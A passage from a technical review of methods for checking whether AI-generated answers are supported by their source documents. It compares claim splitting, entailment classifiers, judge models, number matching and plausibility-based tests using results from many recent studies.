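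Triples also have little room for conditions. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" includes the condition, but the triple (George Harrison, age, 25) omits it unless the extractor fits the album into one of the three slots.

There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, but Metropolitansky and Larson note that it could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Gunjal and Durrett cite earlier work in which one method extracted an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another extracted 32.9. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those.

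### How a split goes wrong

If the splitter leaves out the claim about the population of Paris, the checker finds the other two claims supported and the answer passes with a perfect score. Nothing in the result shows that a claim is missing. Metropolitansky and Larson measured these omissions on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They listed the separate details in each sentence, marked which ones a checker could verify, and used a model to judge whether each splitter's claims covered them.

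| Splitter | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details kept out | Claims that follow from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 19.5% | 89.1% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |

VeriScore extracts selectively and misses nearly half of what it should include. DnD misses the least, partly because it turns almost everything into a claim. Even Claimify misses about one checkable detail in eight. These figures come from Claimify's developers, who used GPT-4o both to produce the claims and to grade them. They also reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of the coverage labels.

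The last column shows the opposite fault, claims that the answer never made. About one DnD claim in nine did not follow from the sentence, its context and the question. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes a case in which the text to be checked credited Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal with founding the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter produced claims that Marcos did *not* found the World Bank, that Rizal did not, and so on. The model had apparently corrected the text while copying it. A source that named the real founders would contradict the original statement but support all of the splitter's claims, so the check would miss the error.

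A lost qualifier is harder to notice. Another text in that study linked France's cancellation of 183 Pakistani visas to Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The splitter kept the cancellations and related deportations but dropped the link to Khan's criticism. If the model had invented that link, a checker would have missed the error.

A lost qualifier can also turn a claim into one about somebody else. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that describes a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is reduced to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a Miller who designs buildings would support it. Missing context is not always harmful. In a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency, only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether restoring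 the missing context changes the evidence or the verdict. Between 78% and 81% of claims passed this test for each of the four splitters. Their checker searched the web, which has pages about many people named Miller. This confusion is less likely with a single supplied document, but it returns when a retriever finds pages about two people with the same name.

Gunjal and Durrett tested claim checking on 726 claims from biographies of people who share names, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The checker had to give the right verdict and base it on the right person's page. It did both for 68.7% of plain atomic facts, and for 73.4% to 76.2% of facts that a model had rewritten with more context.

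The source must also support any context added to a claim. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the source gives the date but never calls the album a compilation, a strict checker rejects the whole claim, which makes the date look unsupported. Gunjal and Durrett wrote evidence with gaps of this kind and found that a simple rewriting prompt caused the problem in 9.6% of claims, and a more cautious prompt in 1.7%. They recommend adding the least detail needed to identify the subject, preferably detail that most sources would mention, such as "rugby player" rather than the name of a former club.

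### When every piece passes and the whole does not

Splitting an answer can also remove the claim that needs checking. In Databricks' MLflow example, the answer dates MLflow's creation to 2018, but the source gives 2018 only as the year it became open source. A splitter might produce "Databricks created MLflow" and "MLflow dates to 2018". The source supports the first, and a lenient checker would accept the second. The check would then miss the error, because neither claim states that MLflow was created in 2018.

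Hu, Long and Wang give a real example. The original statement was that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong to withdraw its approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The three claims split from it were that other countries had proved something, that the regulator had withdrawn approval, and that people had considered hydroxychloroquine a COVID drug. A source could easily support all three claims without supporting the original statement.

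Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, use "patchwork aggregation" for the version that spans several documents, where each document supports one part of a claim but the documents do not describe the same event. They studied a rigid method that splits every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark built from Wikipedia, this cut the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Having the model recheck the evidence against the full claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting hurt performance, rechecking recovered about half of the loss.

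Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which a statement with several parts was left whole, and the checker then accepted it on evidence for only some of them. The Paris population figure would be accepted in the same way.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting can go wrong in so many ways that it might do more harm than good. Hu, Long and Wang tested this by giving the same checkers the same texts, both whole and split into claims. They used the splitting prompts from VeriScore, FActScore and a project called WiCE. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected. Guessing scores 50.

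| Texts | Checker | Whole | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

AlignScore, the weak checker, gained a little from two of the three splitters. MiniCheck, which was much better on the Wikipedia statements, lost 3 to 9 points when those statements were split, but gained slightly from two of the splitters on the longer ChatGPT answers. FActScore's splits, the finest of the three, lowered the stronger checkers' scores the most.

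Hu, Long and Wang explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from *k*₀ to *k*₁, which raises accuracy. It also raises the chance of an error from outside the checker, because the splitter can make mistakes and each new claim needs its own search for evidence. If that chance is *e* for the whole text and *E* for the pieces, splitting helps only when

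*A*(*k*₁) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*₀) × (1 − *e*).

In a made-up example, *e* is 5% and *E* is 15%. A weak checker that improves from 60% to 75% on simpler claims ends up at 64% instead of 57%, while a strong one that improves from 85% to 90% ends up at 77% instead of 81%. The researchers did not measure *e* or *E* separately, so the formula is a way to think about the results, not a prediction.

They did vary complexity directly, by joining one to nine single-sentence claims into one text and having GPT-4o split it into a set number of pieces. For a single claim, the F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) fell from 0.94 when the text was left whole to 0.85 when it was split into nine pieces. For nine claims, it rose from 0.62 for the whole text to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise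 reports that a small Llama checker did not perform best on the finest pieces, and trains a separate model to decide how far to split.

When Hu, Long and Wang had a model find and repair errors in FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score on whole answers. However, *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that a model can introduce new compound claims while fixing old ones.

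Much of the harm in these experiments may come from searching, because the system looked for new evidence on Google or Wikipedia for every claim. A groundedness check doesn't need to search because it already has its source. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, has the closest test to that situation. It compared checking whole statements with checking their atomic facts, using fixed documents for both. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

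Even when the source is fixed, a checker still has to find the right passage in it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) uses 399 complex rumours from Twitter, each already matched to news articles. A model judging whole rumours scored an F1 of 0.56. It scored 0.63 when given the pieces of each rumour, the correct verdict on each piece, and the passages that people had picked out for each. No working system has the correct verdicts in advance. When the model had to use its own guesses and whole articles instead, its score fell to 0.43, well below its score on unsplit rumours.

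Numerical claims may be an exception. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of real claims containing numbers, breaking claims into questions improved verdicts, most of all for claims that were partly right. *QuanTemp* attributes this to better retrieval of evidence, so the gain may not carry over when the source is already provided.

### Checking whole sentences or marking words

For a simple pass or fail on a short answer, these results favour leaving sentences whole, at least with a strong checker. A whole sentence keeps its conditions, its causal links and the words around its pronouns, and there is no splitting step that could lose or invent information. The checker must be strict, however. Databricks' judge, for example, rejects the one-sentence Paris answer without splitting it because it is instructed to look for anything missing from the source.

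The main benefit of splitting is that it shows where an answer goes wrong, which an overall verdict does not. None of the comparisons above measured this benefit. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined models' step-by-step reasoning about supplied documents and found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step still reached the right final answer. A system that corrects its own text needs to know which step or statement to change. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing system that splits each paragraph into atomic claims and compares them with summaries of the cited references. It checks doubtful claims against the full text, then rewrites or deletes those that fail. In the Paris answer, it could remove the population claim and keep the rest.

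Marking the unsupported words would also show where the error is, without any rewriting. Maynez and colleagues' annotators did this with news summaries, and in the Paris answer they would mark "and has a population of 10 million people". This works well for added details, which have words of their own, but less well for wrong connections. In the MLflow answer, "Databricks", "created" and "2018" all have a basis in the source, so two annotators could reasonably mark different words. A dropped qualifier is harder still. If a source reports that a drug may reduce pain and the answer leaves out "may", there is no word to mark, but a checker that compares the whole claim with the source can still reject it.

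## Deciding whether the source supports a claim

Once a claim can stand alone, a checker compares it with the source and returns a verdict. Retrieved documents can run to many pages, and a model that reads a long source all at once can miss the one sentence that matters. Developers therefore have to choose which text to give the checker, and a poor choice can lead to a wrong verdict even if the checker compares the claim with that text correctly.

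### Choosing what the checker sees

The checker needs exactly the text that the answering model had. If a retrieval system gave the model five documents and the checker gets only three of them, claims from the other two will look invented. It is harder to notice when the checker has text that the model didn't, such as a newer version of a page, or a whole manual when the model had one chapter. The checker can then pass a detail that the model made up and happened to get right.

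Many systems then split the source into passages, which can cause problems even with the Paris source. If it is split into single sentences, the second passage is "It lies on the Seine", which doesn't identify "it". The first passage doesn't mention a river. Neither passage alone supports the claim that Paris lies on the Seine, although together they do.

Overlapping passages solve this when the evidence is in neighbouring sentences. They don't help when it is further apart, as in an example that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, use to explain their checker. The source is a short policy, which in slightly reworded form reads:

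1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for the promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. A free trial runs for 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one promotional extension of seven days.

The claim is that new users who have verified their identity can get one seven-day extension of the free trial. Its support is spread across sentences 1, 2 and 4. With two-sentence passages that overlap by one sentence, the checker gets sentences 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. No passage contains both the extension and the conditions for getting it, so the checker labels the claim "not in context" all three times. It finds the support only when it checks the claim again against all four sentences together.

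Some systems save time by searching for the most relevant passages and checking the claim against only those. This can also lose evidence. A search that kept only the two policy sentences most similar to the claim would drop at least one that the claim needs.

Yu and colleagues' system raised fewer false alarms with longer passages. With passages of 15 sentences, between 64% and 68% of the answers it flagged had an error, compared with 77% or 78% with passages of 25 or 35 sentences. It caught about nine in ten flawed answers at every length. Lost evidence may not fully explain the difference. At 15 sentences, a larger overlap between passages should have kept more evidence together, but it made the false alarms worse. It also roughly doubled the number of passages, which gave the judge model more chances to find a contradiction that wasn't there.

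### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to one. It learns from large collections of text pairs, each with one of those labels. It doesn't generate text or explain its results, so it takes little compute to run.

SummaC, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2022, applied such a classifier to summaries. It paired every source sentence with every summary sentence and produced a matrix of entailment scores. A high score indicates that the source sentence supports the summary sentence. Each score considers only one source sentence, so the matrix cannot capture support that is spread across several. For example, if the source gives George Harrison's date of birth in one sentence and the release date of "Wonderwall Music" in another, neither sentence alone is enough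 to establish that he was 25 when the album came out.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, August 2026) presents HallDetect, a system that compares claims with passages of several lengths. It uses the whole source as one passage, then cuts it into halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which gives at most 31 passages. A small language model splits the answer into claims, and a classifier with 435 million parameters compares every claim with every passage. The limit of 31 reduces the computation needed for long documents, but the shortest passages get longer as the source does. In a document of 1,600 sentences, the shortest passages are 100 sentences long.

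For each claim, HallDetect takes the highest entailment probability from any passage and subtracts the highest contradiction probability from any passage:

score = max *P*(entailment) − max *P*(contradiction)

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about a city's transit plan. The probabilities are invented to show how the method works:

| Claim | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
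|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line. | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion. | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will feature underground parking. | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The story quotes the mayor in favour of the expansion and never mentions parking. The parking claim is the same kind of error as the claim about the population of Paris, and it fails here only because the classifier gave a 0.21 probability that a sentence about bus routes contradicts it. If that probability had been 0.02, the score would have been +0.04.

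HallDetect flags an answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores) and flags the answer if the mean is 0.5 or lower. A detail the source doesn't mention can therefore get through with a score just above zero if the answer contains enough correct claims. For example, an answer with two claims at 0.9 and an invented one at 0.04 has a mean of 0.32 and fails. With nine claims at 0.9 and the same invented one, the mean is 0.66 and the answer passes.

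Oukelmoun and colleagues compared HallDetect with other methods that run on a single consumer graphics card. HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the flawed news summaries, depending on which model split the summaries into claims, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were fine. The same classifier caught only 52% when given each whole article and summary at once, although 83% of its flags were right. HallDetect also scored highest on deliberately corrupted summaries. It scored highest on dialogue summaries too, but the score was very low because nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. Its results on biomedical questions were mixed.

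HallDetect both splits the answer and varies the passages, so comparing it with the whole-article classifier can't show which change helped. The researchers also didn't test HallDetect against MiniCheck, which they consider its closest competitor, and they name that comparison as the most important next experiment.

### Small models trained on manufactured errors

Standard entailment data doesn't resemble the cases a groundedness checker handles, according to *MiniCheck*. One sentence from a language model may contain several facts, and the evidence for each may be spread over several sentences of the source. Human-labeled collections of real errors are small, and researchers mostly reserve them for testing. The MiniCheck team therefore used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate training examples.

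Their first method starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For Harrison's age, they could be his date of birth and the album's release date.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
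4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the remaining material doesn't support the fact, this becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

Both examples contain the same claim, so the model can't tell them apart by how plausible the claim sounds. The two documents also cover the same subject in similar words, so the only reliable difference is whether the evidence is complete.

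A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, the researchers delete the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 identifies which facts in the summary are no longer supported. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 more from an existing entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong.

The trained model scores a claim against a document. A score above 0.5 means "supported", and any other score means "unsupported". The largest version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on a benchmark of ten datasets at a four-hundredth of the cost, and beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points.

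If there are several documents, MiniCheck checks the claim against each one and keeps the best result. This assumes that a single document contains all the evidence. If one page gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date, MiniCheck will flag a claim that the pages support only when combined. Joining the documents before checking fixes this, but the researchers didn't find it necessary for their datasets.

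More recent work has mostly reduced the resources needed to train such checkers. In *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used only 2% to 3% of an existing pool of labelled examples. They reworded each example by translating it into another language and back, then trained a model to treat the different versions as equivalent while separating supported from unsupported claims about the same document. On an 11-task version of MiniCheck's benchmark, the model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) was 81.0 with 2% of the pool and 81.6 with 3%, ahead of the other small checkers in the comparison.

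### Judge models that quote their evidence

A judge model gets the source, the claim and written instructions, and it can explain its verdict. Many developers have it quote the relevant part of the source before giving its verdict. A program can then confirm that the quotation occurs in the source, and a person can read the quotation instead of the whole source. But an accurate quotation may not support the claim. For example, a judge checking the claim that Databricks created MLflow in 2018 could accurately quote a sentence that dates MLflow's open-source release to 2018, which doesn't establish when MLflow was created.

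Yu and colleagues built RT4CHART, published in March 2026, around such evidence. The default judge is GPT-4o mini, and passages are 25 sentences long with an overlap of 10. After a model has split the answer into claims, the check has three steps:

1. The judge compares the claim with every passage and labels it entailed, contradicted or not in context each time.
2. A fixed rule combines the labels. One contradiction anywhere makes the claim contradicted. If there is none, one entailment makes it entailed. Otherwise it is not in context.
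3. The judge checks the claim again against the full source and has to extract the evidence afresh before giving the final label. If a passage seemed to support or contradict the claim, the judge gets that passage as a hint about where to look. If no passage did, it searches without a hint.

The last step can change any label. It can accept a claim whose evidence was in separate passages, as in the free-trial policy, or reject one that a passage supported only when read out of context. A claim with the final label "not in context" must come with no evidence.

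On 408 answers from a public collection called RAGTruth, RT4CHART caught 72% of the flawed answers, and 85% of its flags were right. Its F1 was 0.776, while the best of four other detectors scored 0.424. Most of that lead comes from the judge model rather than the procedure, since the same model scored 0.727 when a single prompt gave it the whole source and the whole answer. The three steps helped much more with finding the words at fault, where F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.40. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, which the researchers had relabelled themselves with a model's help, RT4CHART scored 0.845 and the best alternative 0.724. Checking each answer cost about one US cent.

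The full-source step caught more flawed answers on both test sets but did not reduce false alarms, although the free-trial example suggests it should mainly do so by clearing supported claims. On the 408 answers, it raised the share of flawed answers caught from 66% to 72% and left the accuracy of the flags almost unchanged. On the larger set, false alarms rose enough to leave F1 unchanged.

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, tested how much the evidence sentences contribute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to go through an answer sentence by sentence, list the evidence for each, name the type of any error, explain it and correct it. The training errors were again manufactured, this time from six types:

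| Error type | How the researchers create it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Change what happened, or turn a forecast into a fact | "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew" |
| Entity | Swap a name, or shorten a term until it means something else | "Net revenue attributable to the parent company" becomes "net revenue" |
| Circumstance | Swap a time, place or other detail | A 2018 release becomes a 2017 release |
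| Co-reference | Swap pronouns, or give one subject another's actions | Two people's careers become one person's |
| Discourse link | Reverse a cause or an order of events | "Sales fell after the strike" becomes "the strike followed a fall in sales" |
| Extrinsic | Add a plausible name, event or number from outside | Paris gains a population of 10 million |

The full model gave the right label 90.9% of the time, averaged over the six types and error-free answers. A version trained without the evidence sentences reached 69.9%. This is good evidence that learning to find the relevant sentences helps a small model, but a large general model might not improve by the same amount if a developer just asked it for quotations.

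The test errors also came from the same process as the training errors. When Bai and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, create the errors, the score fell to 80.7%. On six existing benchmarks that test only whether a claim is supported, the Llama version averaged 77.5, a version based on Qwen averaged 83.7, and MiniCheck averaged 81.4. GPT-5, the best general model in the comparison, averaged 85.9.

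General models had uneven results on the manufactured errors. GPT-4o correctly labelled 84% of the added details but only 3% of the reversed links, and no general model got above 27% on reversed links. Checkers got no credit for flagging an error but naming the wrong type, so these figures understate how many errors the models would have flagged. The pattern makes sense because an added detail, such as a population, brings new words into the answer, while a reversed link uses only words already in the source.

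### Matching numbers and names

Some of the work doesn't need a language model. A program can extract every number, date and name from an answer and search the source for each one. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a system of this kind from the software company FlowX.AI, which sells AI agents to banks and insurers. They give a worked example with invented figures, an invoice total of €1,234.56:

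| Test | Weight | €1,234.56 (correct) | €1,243.56 (digits swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure appears in the source | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| It appears next to a label such as "Total Due" | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| It is a well-formed amount | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| It is within a plausible range | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** |

The program can also check that the line items add up to the total. The two amounts are equally plausible, and only comparing them with the document shows which one it supports.

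Formatting complicates the search, because "1,234.56" may appear in the document as "1 234,56". Many programs therefore also accept near matches, which is risky for numbers. Seven of the eight characters in "1,243.56" still line up with the correct total, so a tolerant match would accept the kind of error the check is meant to catch. It is safer to convert both figures to plain numbers and compare those.

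In July 2026 Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the matching score ranked flawed answers below sound ones. Matching scored 0.64, while two judge models scored 0.85 and 0.84. Matching did best, at 0.67, on text that a model had written from structured records such as business listings. It was close to guessing on summaries and answers to questions, at 0.58 and 0.57. Its F1 over all the answers was 0.56, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.52, because about 35% of them had errors.

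These results are poor for a general checker, and averaging the matching score with a judge's score barely changed the judge's performance. The paper calls matching a strong detector for structured records, which overstates a score of 0.67. Matching is still useful for flagging numbers that don't appear in the source in any format and can't be calculated from it, since these are almost certainly unsupported. A match doesn't show that a claim is supported, because the number may be attached to the wrong thing, like the year in the MLflow answer.

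### Why "not mentioned" needs its own label

MiniCheck returns only "supported" or "unsupported", because contradictions were rare in its benchmark. Two labels are enough to decide whether to flag a claim, but not what to do about it. If the source contradicts the claim, an editor can replace the wrong detail with the right one. If the source doesn't mention it, the editor has to delete the claim or find another source. The passage search may also have missed something, which is worth checking.

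Judge models tend to confuse claims that the source contradicts with claims that it doesn't address. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then had a judge check the claims against Wikipedia and other websites. Their prompt offers three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. The judge can choose "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict is always "insufficient".

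In the prompt's examples, evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it opened in 1920. If the evidence shows only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes, the verdict is "insufficient", however doubtful the date may seem.

Even with this rule, the judge sometimes labelled a claim refuted when its own explanation said that the evidence didn't mention the claim. Saeed and Razniewski added a program that searches the explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes the verdict when it finds one. It corrected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts. A human annotator reviewed 33 verdicts of each kind and agreed with 31 of the "insufficient" ones, 29 of the "supported" ones and 27 of the "refuted" ones. The last figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that the annotator considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted in all.

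In articles that GPT-5 mini wrote on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 30.5% of claims were "insufficient" and 1.2% were refuted. A single "unsupported" label would have combined them into 31.7%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of false claims.

An omission counts as evidence against a claim when the source gives a complete list. If a contract covers "only fire and theft", it contradicts the claim that it covers flooding. Without "only", the strict verdict is "not mentioned", although many readers would treat the list as complete.

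Detecting contradictions is also harder than detecting that something is wrong. RT4CHART caught 92% of all flawed answers in the larger test set, but only 41% of those in which a claim contradicted the source. Developers should therefore trust a checker's decision to flag a claim more than the reason it gives.

### Rounding, sums and other borderline inferences

Some claims follow from the source only after a small calculation. The strict standard that Rashkin and colleagues gave their annotators allows no assumptions beyond the text, but arithmetic and fixed definitions add no new facts. On that basis, these verdicts are reasonable:

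| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The city had 2,103,778 inhabitants. | It had about 2.1 million. | Supported |
| The city had about 2.1 million inhabitants. | It had 2,103,778. | Not mentioned |
| 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill. | 100 people fell ill. | Supported |
| 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill. | 100 passengers fell ill. | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | It lasts two weeks. | Supported |
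| The plan costs $4.2 million. | It costs about €3.6 million. | Not mentioned |

When a claim gives a less precise figure than the source, a checker can round the source's figure to the same precision and compare the two. A claim with a more precise figure than the source is unsupported, even if the two figures are compatible, because the source doesn't give the extra digits.

Two counts can be added only if the groups don't overlap. Nobody is both passenger and crew, so the two numbers add up to 100 people. But if 40 passengers had a fever and 30 had a cough, the number with at least one of these symptoms could be from 40 to 70. The illness example is adapted from an error that Yu and colleagues found when they relabelled RAGTruth. The model had written "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators had missed the error.

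Converting days to weeks or metres to feet relies on a fixed definition, but the source has to supply both an exchange rate and a date for a conversion from dollars to euros.

Conclusions drawn from two passages are harder to check, because combining the passages may require an assumption. Yu and colleagues label the free-trial claim as entailed, but a strict reader could object that the policy allows eligible users to *request* an extension, while the claim is that they can *receive* one. Also, "only new users are eligible" excludes existing users but doesn't mean that every new user qualifies. A company that had to honour its chatbot's answers might well prefer the stricter reading.

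In an example from *MiniCheck*, combining passages shows that a claim is unsupported. A guest on a news programme says that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as factors outside their control. An expert replies that these are within the airlines' control, but then accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it for labour. A summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The expert's first sentence seems to support the summary, and only the next one shows that the summary is wrong about the weather.

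Checkers often miss it when a claim drops a hedge from the source. "The company forecast growth" doesn't support the claim "The company grew". It doesn't contradict the claim either, since the growth may have happened, so the verdict is "not mentioned". The same applies when a claim drops an attribution. In the transit story, the mayor said that the expansion would cut commutes by about fifteen minutes. That supports the claim that she said so, but not the claim that commutes will get shorter.

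Yu and colleagues labelled 3,540 additional errors in RAGTruth, of which 621 were inferences presented as facts. In one example, the source said that a student fraternity would have to establish damages if it sued a magazine for defamation, but the model answered that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". The researchers acknowledge that RT4CHART also misses such changes when the answer and the source cover the same subject. A developer can reduce the risk by having the judge compare words such as "may", "plans to" and "according to" in a separate step, although none of these studies tested that.

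### The population of Paris

The original Paris example avoids these difficulties. The source fits into a single passage, so no text is lost by splitting it. It contains no numbers, so a matching program finds nothing to compare with 10 million. A judge has no sentence to quote, an entailment classifier should put most of its probability on "neutral", and MiniCheck should return "unsupported". The verdict is "not mentioned", unless a judge relies on its own knowledge of Paris.

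A longer source can change the verdict. Suppose it also gave the city's population as 2,103,778. Most readers would assume the answer was about the same city, so the source would contradict the claim. If the source gave only the figure for the urban unit, 10,785,092, a lenient checker would probably pass the claim, but a strict one would not, because that number rounds to 11 million and describes an area much larger than the city. The source would fully support "more than 10 million people live in the Paris urban unit" if the answer also gave the year of the count.

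## Why plausibility fails as an automated test

A checker that compares the claim about 10 million people with its two-sentence source should return "not mentioned". Many automated methods instead estimate how likely a claim is to be true and flag the unlikely ones, which takes little computation and needs no source. These methods can catch absurd errors, but they are likely to miss invented details.

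A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to come next. When it adds something the source doesn't contain, it usually draws on what it learned about the topic in training, so the addition tends to be plausible. A model writing about Paris is far more likely to add "10 million people" than "40 million people". A plausibility test checks for the same likelihood that led the model to add the detail, so a test that runs on a similar model, trained on similar text, will probably accept it. This is an inference from how models work, and it doesn't cover every error. A model can swap two digits while copying, or attach a year to the wrong event, and some of those mistakes look odd enough for a plausibility test to catch.

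As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of 10,000 claims are unsupported. A plausibility test and a source check each pass 95% of the supported claims, but the plausibility test passes 90% of the unsupported ones, while the source check passes only 20%.

| | Supported claims that pass | Unsupported claims that pass | Unsupported share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 9,500 | 500 | 5.0% |
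| Plausibility test | 9,025 | 450 | 4.7% |
| Source check | 9,025 | 100 | 1.1% |

The plausibility test flags 525 claims, of which 475 are false alarms. If a test passes a share *a* of supported claims and a share *b* of unsupported ones, the ratio of unsupported to supported claims among those that pass is *b*/*a* times the original ratio. This factor is 0.95 for the plausibility test and 0.21 for the source check. Making a test stricter lowers the factor only if *b* falls by a larger proportion than *a*.

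If *b* is larger than *a*, the test makes matters worse. This could happen when a source contains unusual facts. For example, if a shop accepts returns for 17 days, the supported claim "within 17 days" may seem less likely than an invented "within 30 days".

### The model's own confidence

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. A simple confidence score for a claim of *n* tokens is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities:

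confidence = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Suppose that after "The population of Paris is", a model gives "10 million" a probability of 0.2 and "40 million" a probability of 0.0001. A confidence test will pass "10 million" and flag "40 million", whatever figure the source gives. Now suppose the source gives a village's population as 4,817. A model with no training data about the village can't distinguish that number from thousands of others, so the supported claim gets a low score.

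*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 ways of judging a claim without evidence, using nine datasets and three small open models. On AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, the probability of the claim's wording scored 0.69 on average. Asking the model to rate the claim in words scored 0.72, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.73. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.84.

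These are respectable scores for detecting falsehood, the task Vazhentsev and colleagues set themselves, which they explicitly distinguish from checking faithfulness to a retrieved text. For a groundedness check, a better memory can even be a disadvantage, because a model that has learned the population of the Paris urban area will be more confident in a claim about it even when the source doesn't include the figure.

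Wording probability also failed on the least-known subjects tested and worked better on better-known ones. This makes it a poor fit for retrieval-augmented generation, which developers often use because the facts are in private or recent documents that were not in the model's training data.

Plausibility is also a poor test when facts have recently changed. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested filters meant to keep models from learning lies told by their users. One filter compares the probability of a user's claim with that of the model's own preferred answer, and holds the claim back if the gap is large. It separated lies about well-known facts from true facts that were new to the model with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83, but scored 0.53, close to chance, when separating lies from legitimate updates of known facts. The filter detects disagreement with the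 model's existing answer, so a correct new population figure looks much like a false one.

### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT (Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, 2023) was an early way to look for invented content without a source or access to a model's probabilities. It has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness, and checks whether the other answers agree with the first. Facts the model has learned should recur across the answers, while invented details should vary.

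Checking whether repeated answers agree can expose unstable guesses, such as the birth date of an obscure footballer, but it misses errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such errors stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger. It tested four kinds of error detector, including some not based on agreement, and all of them had clear trouble detecting repeated errors.

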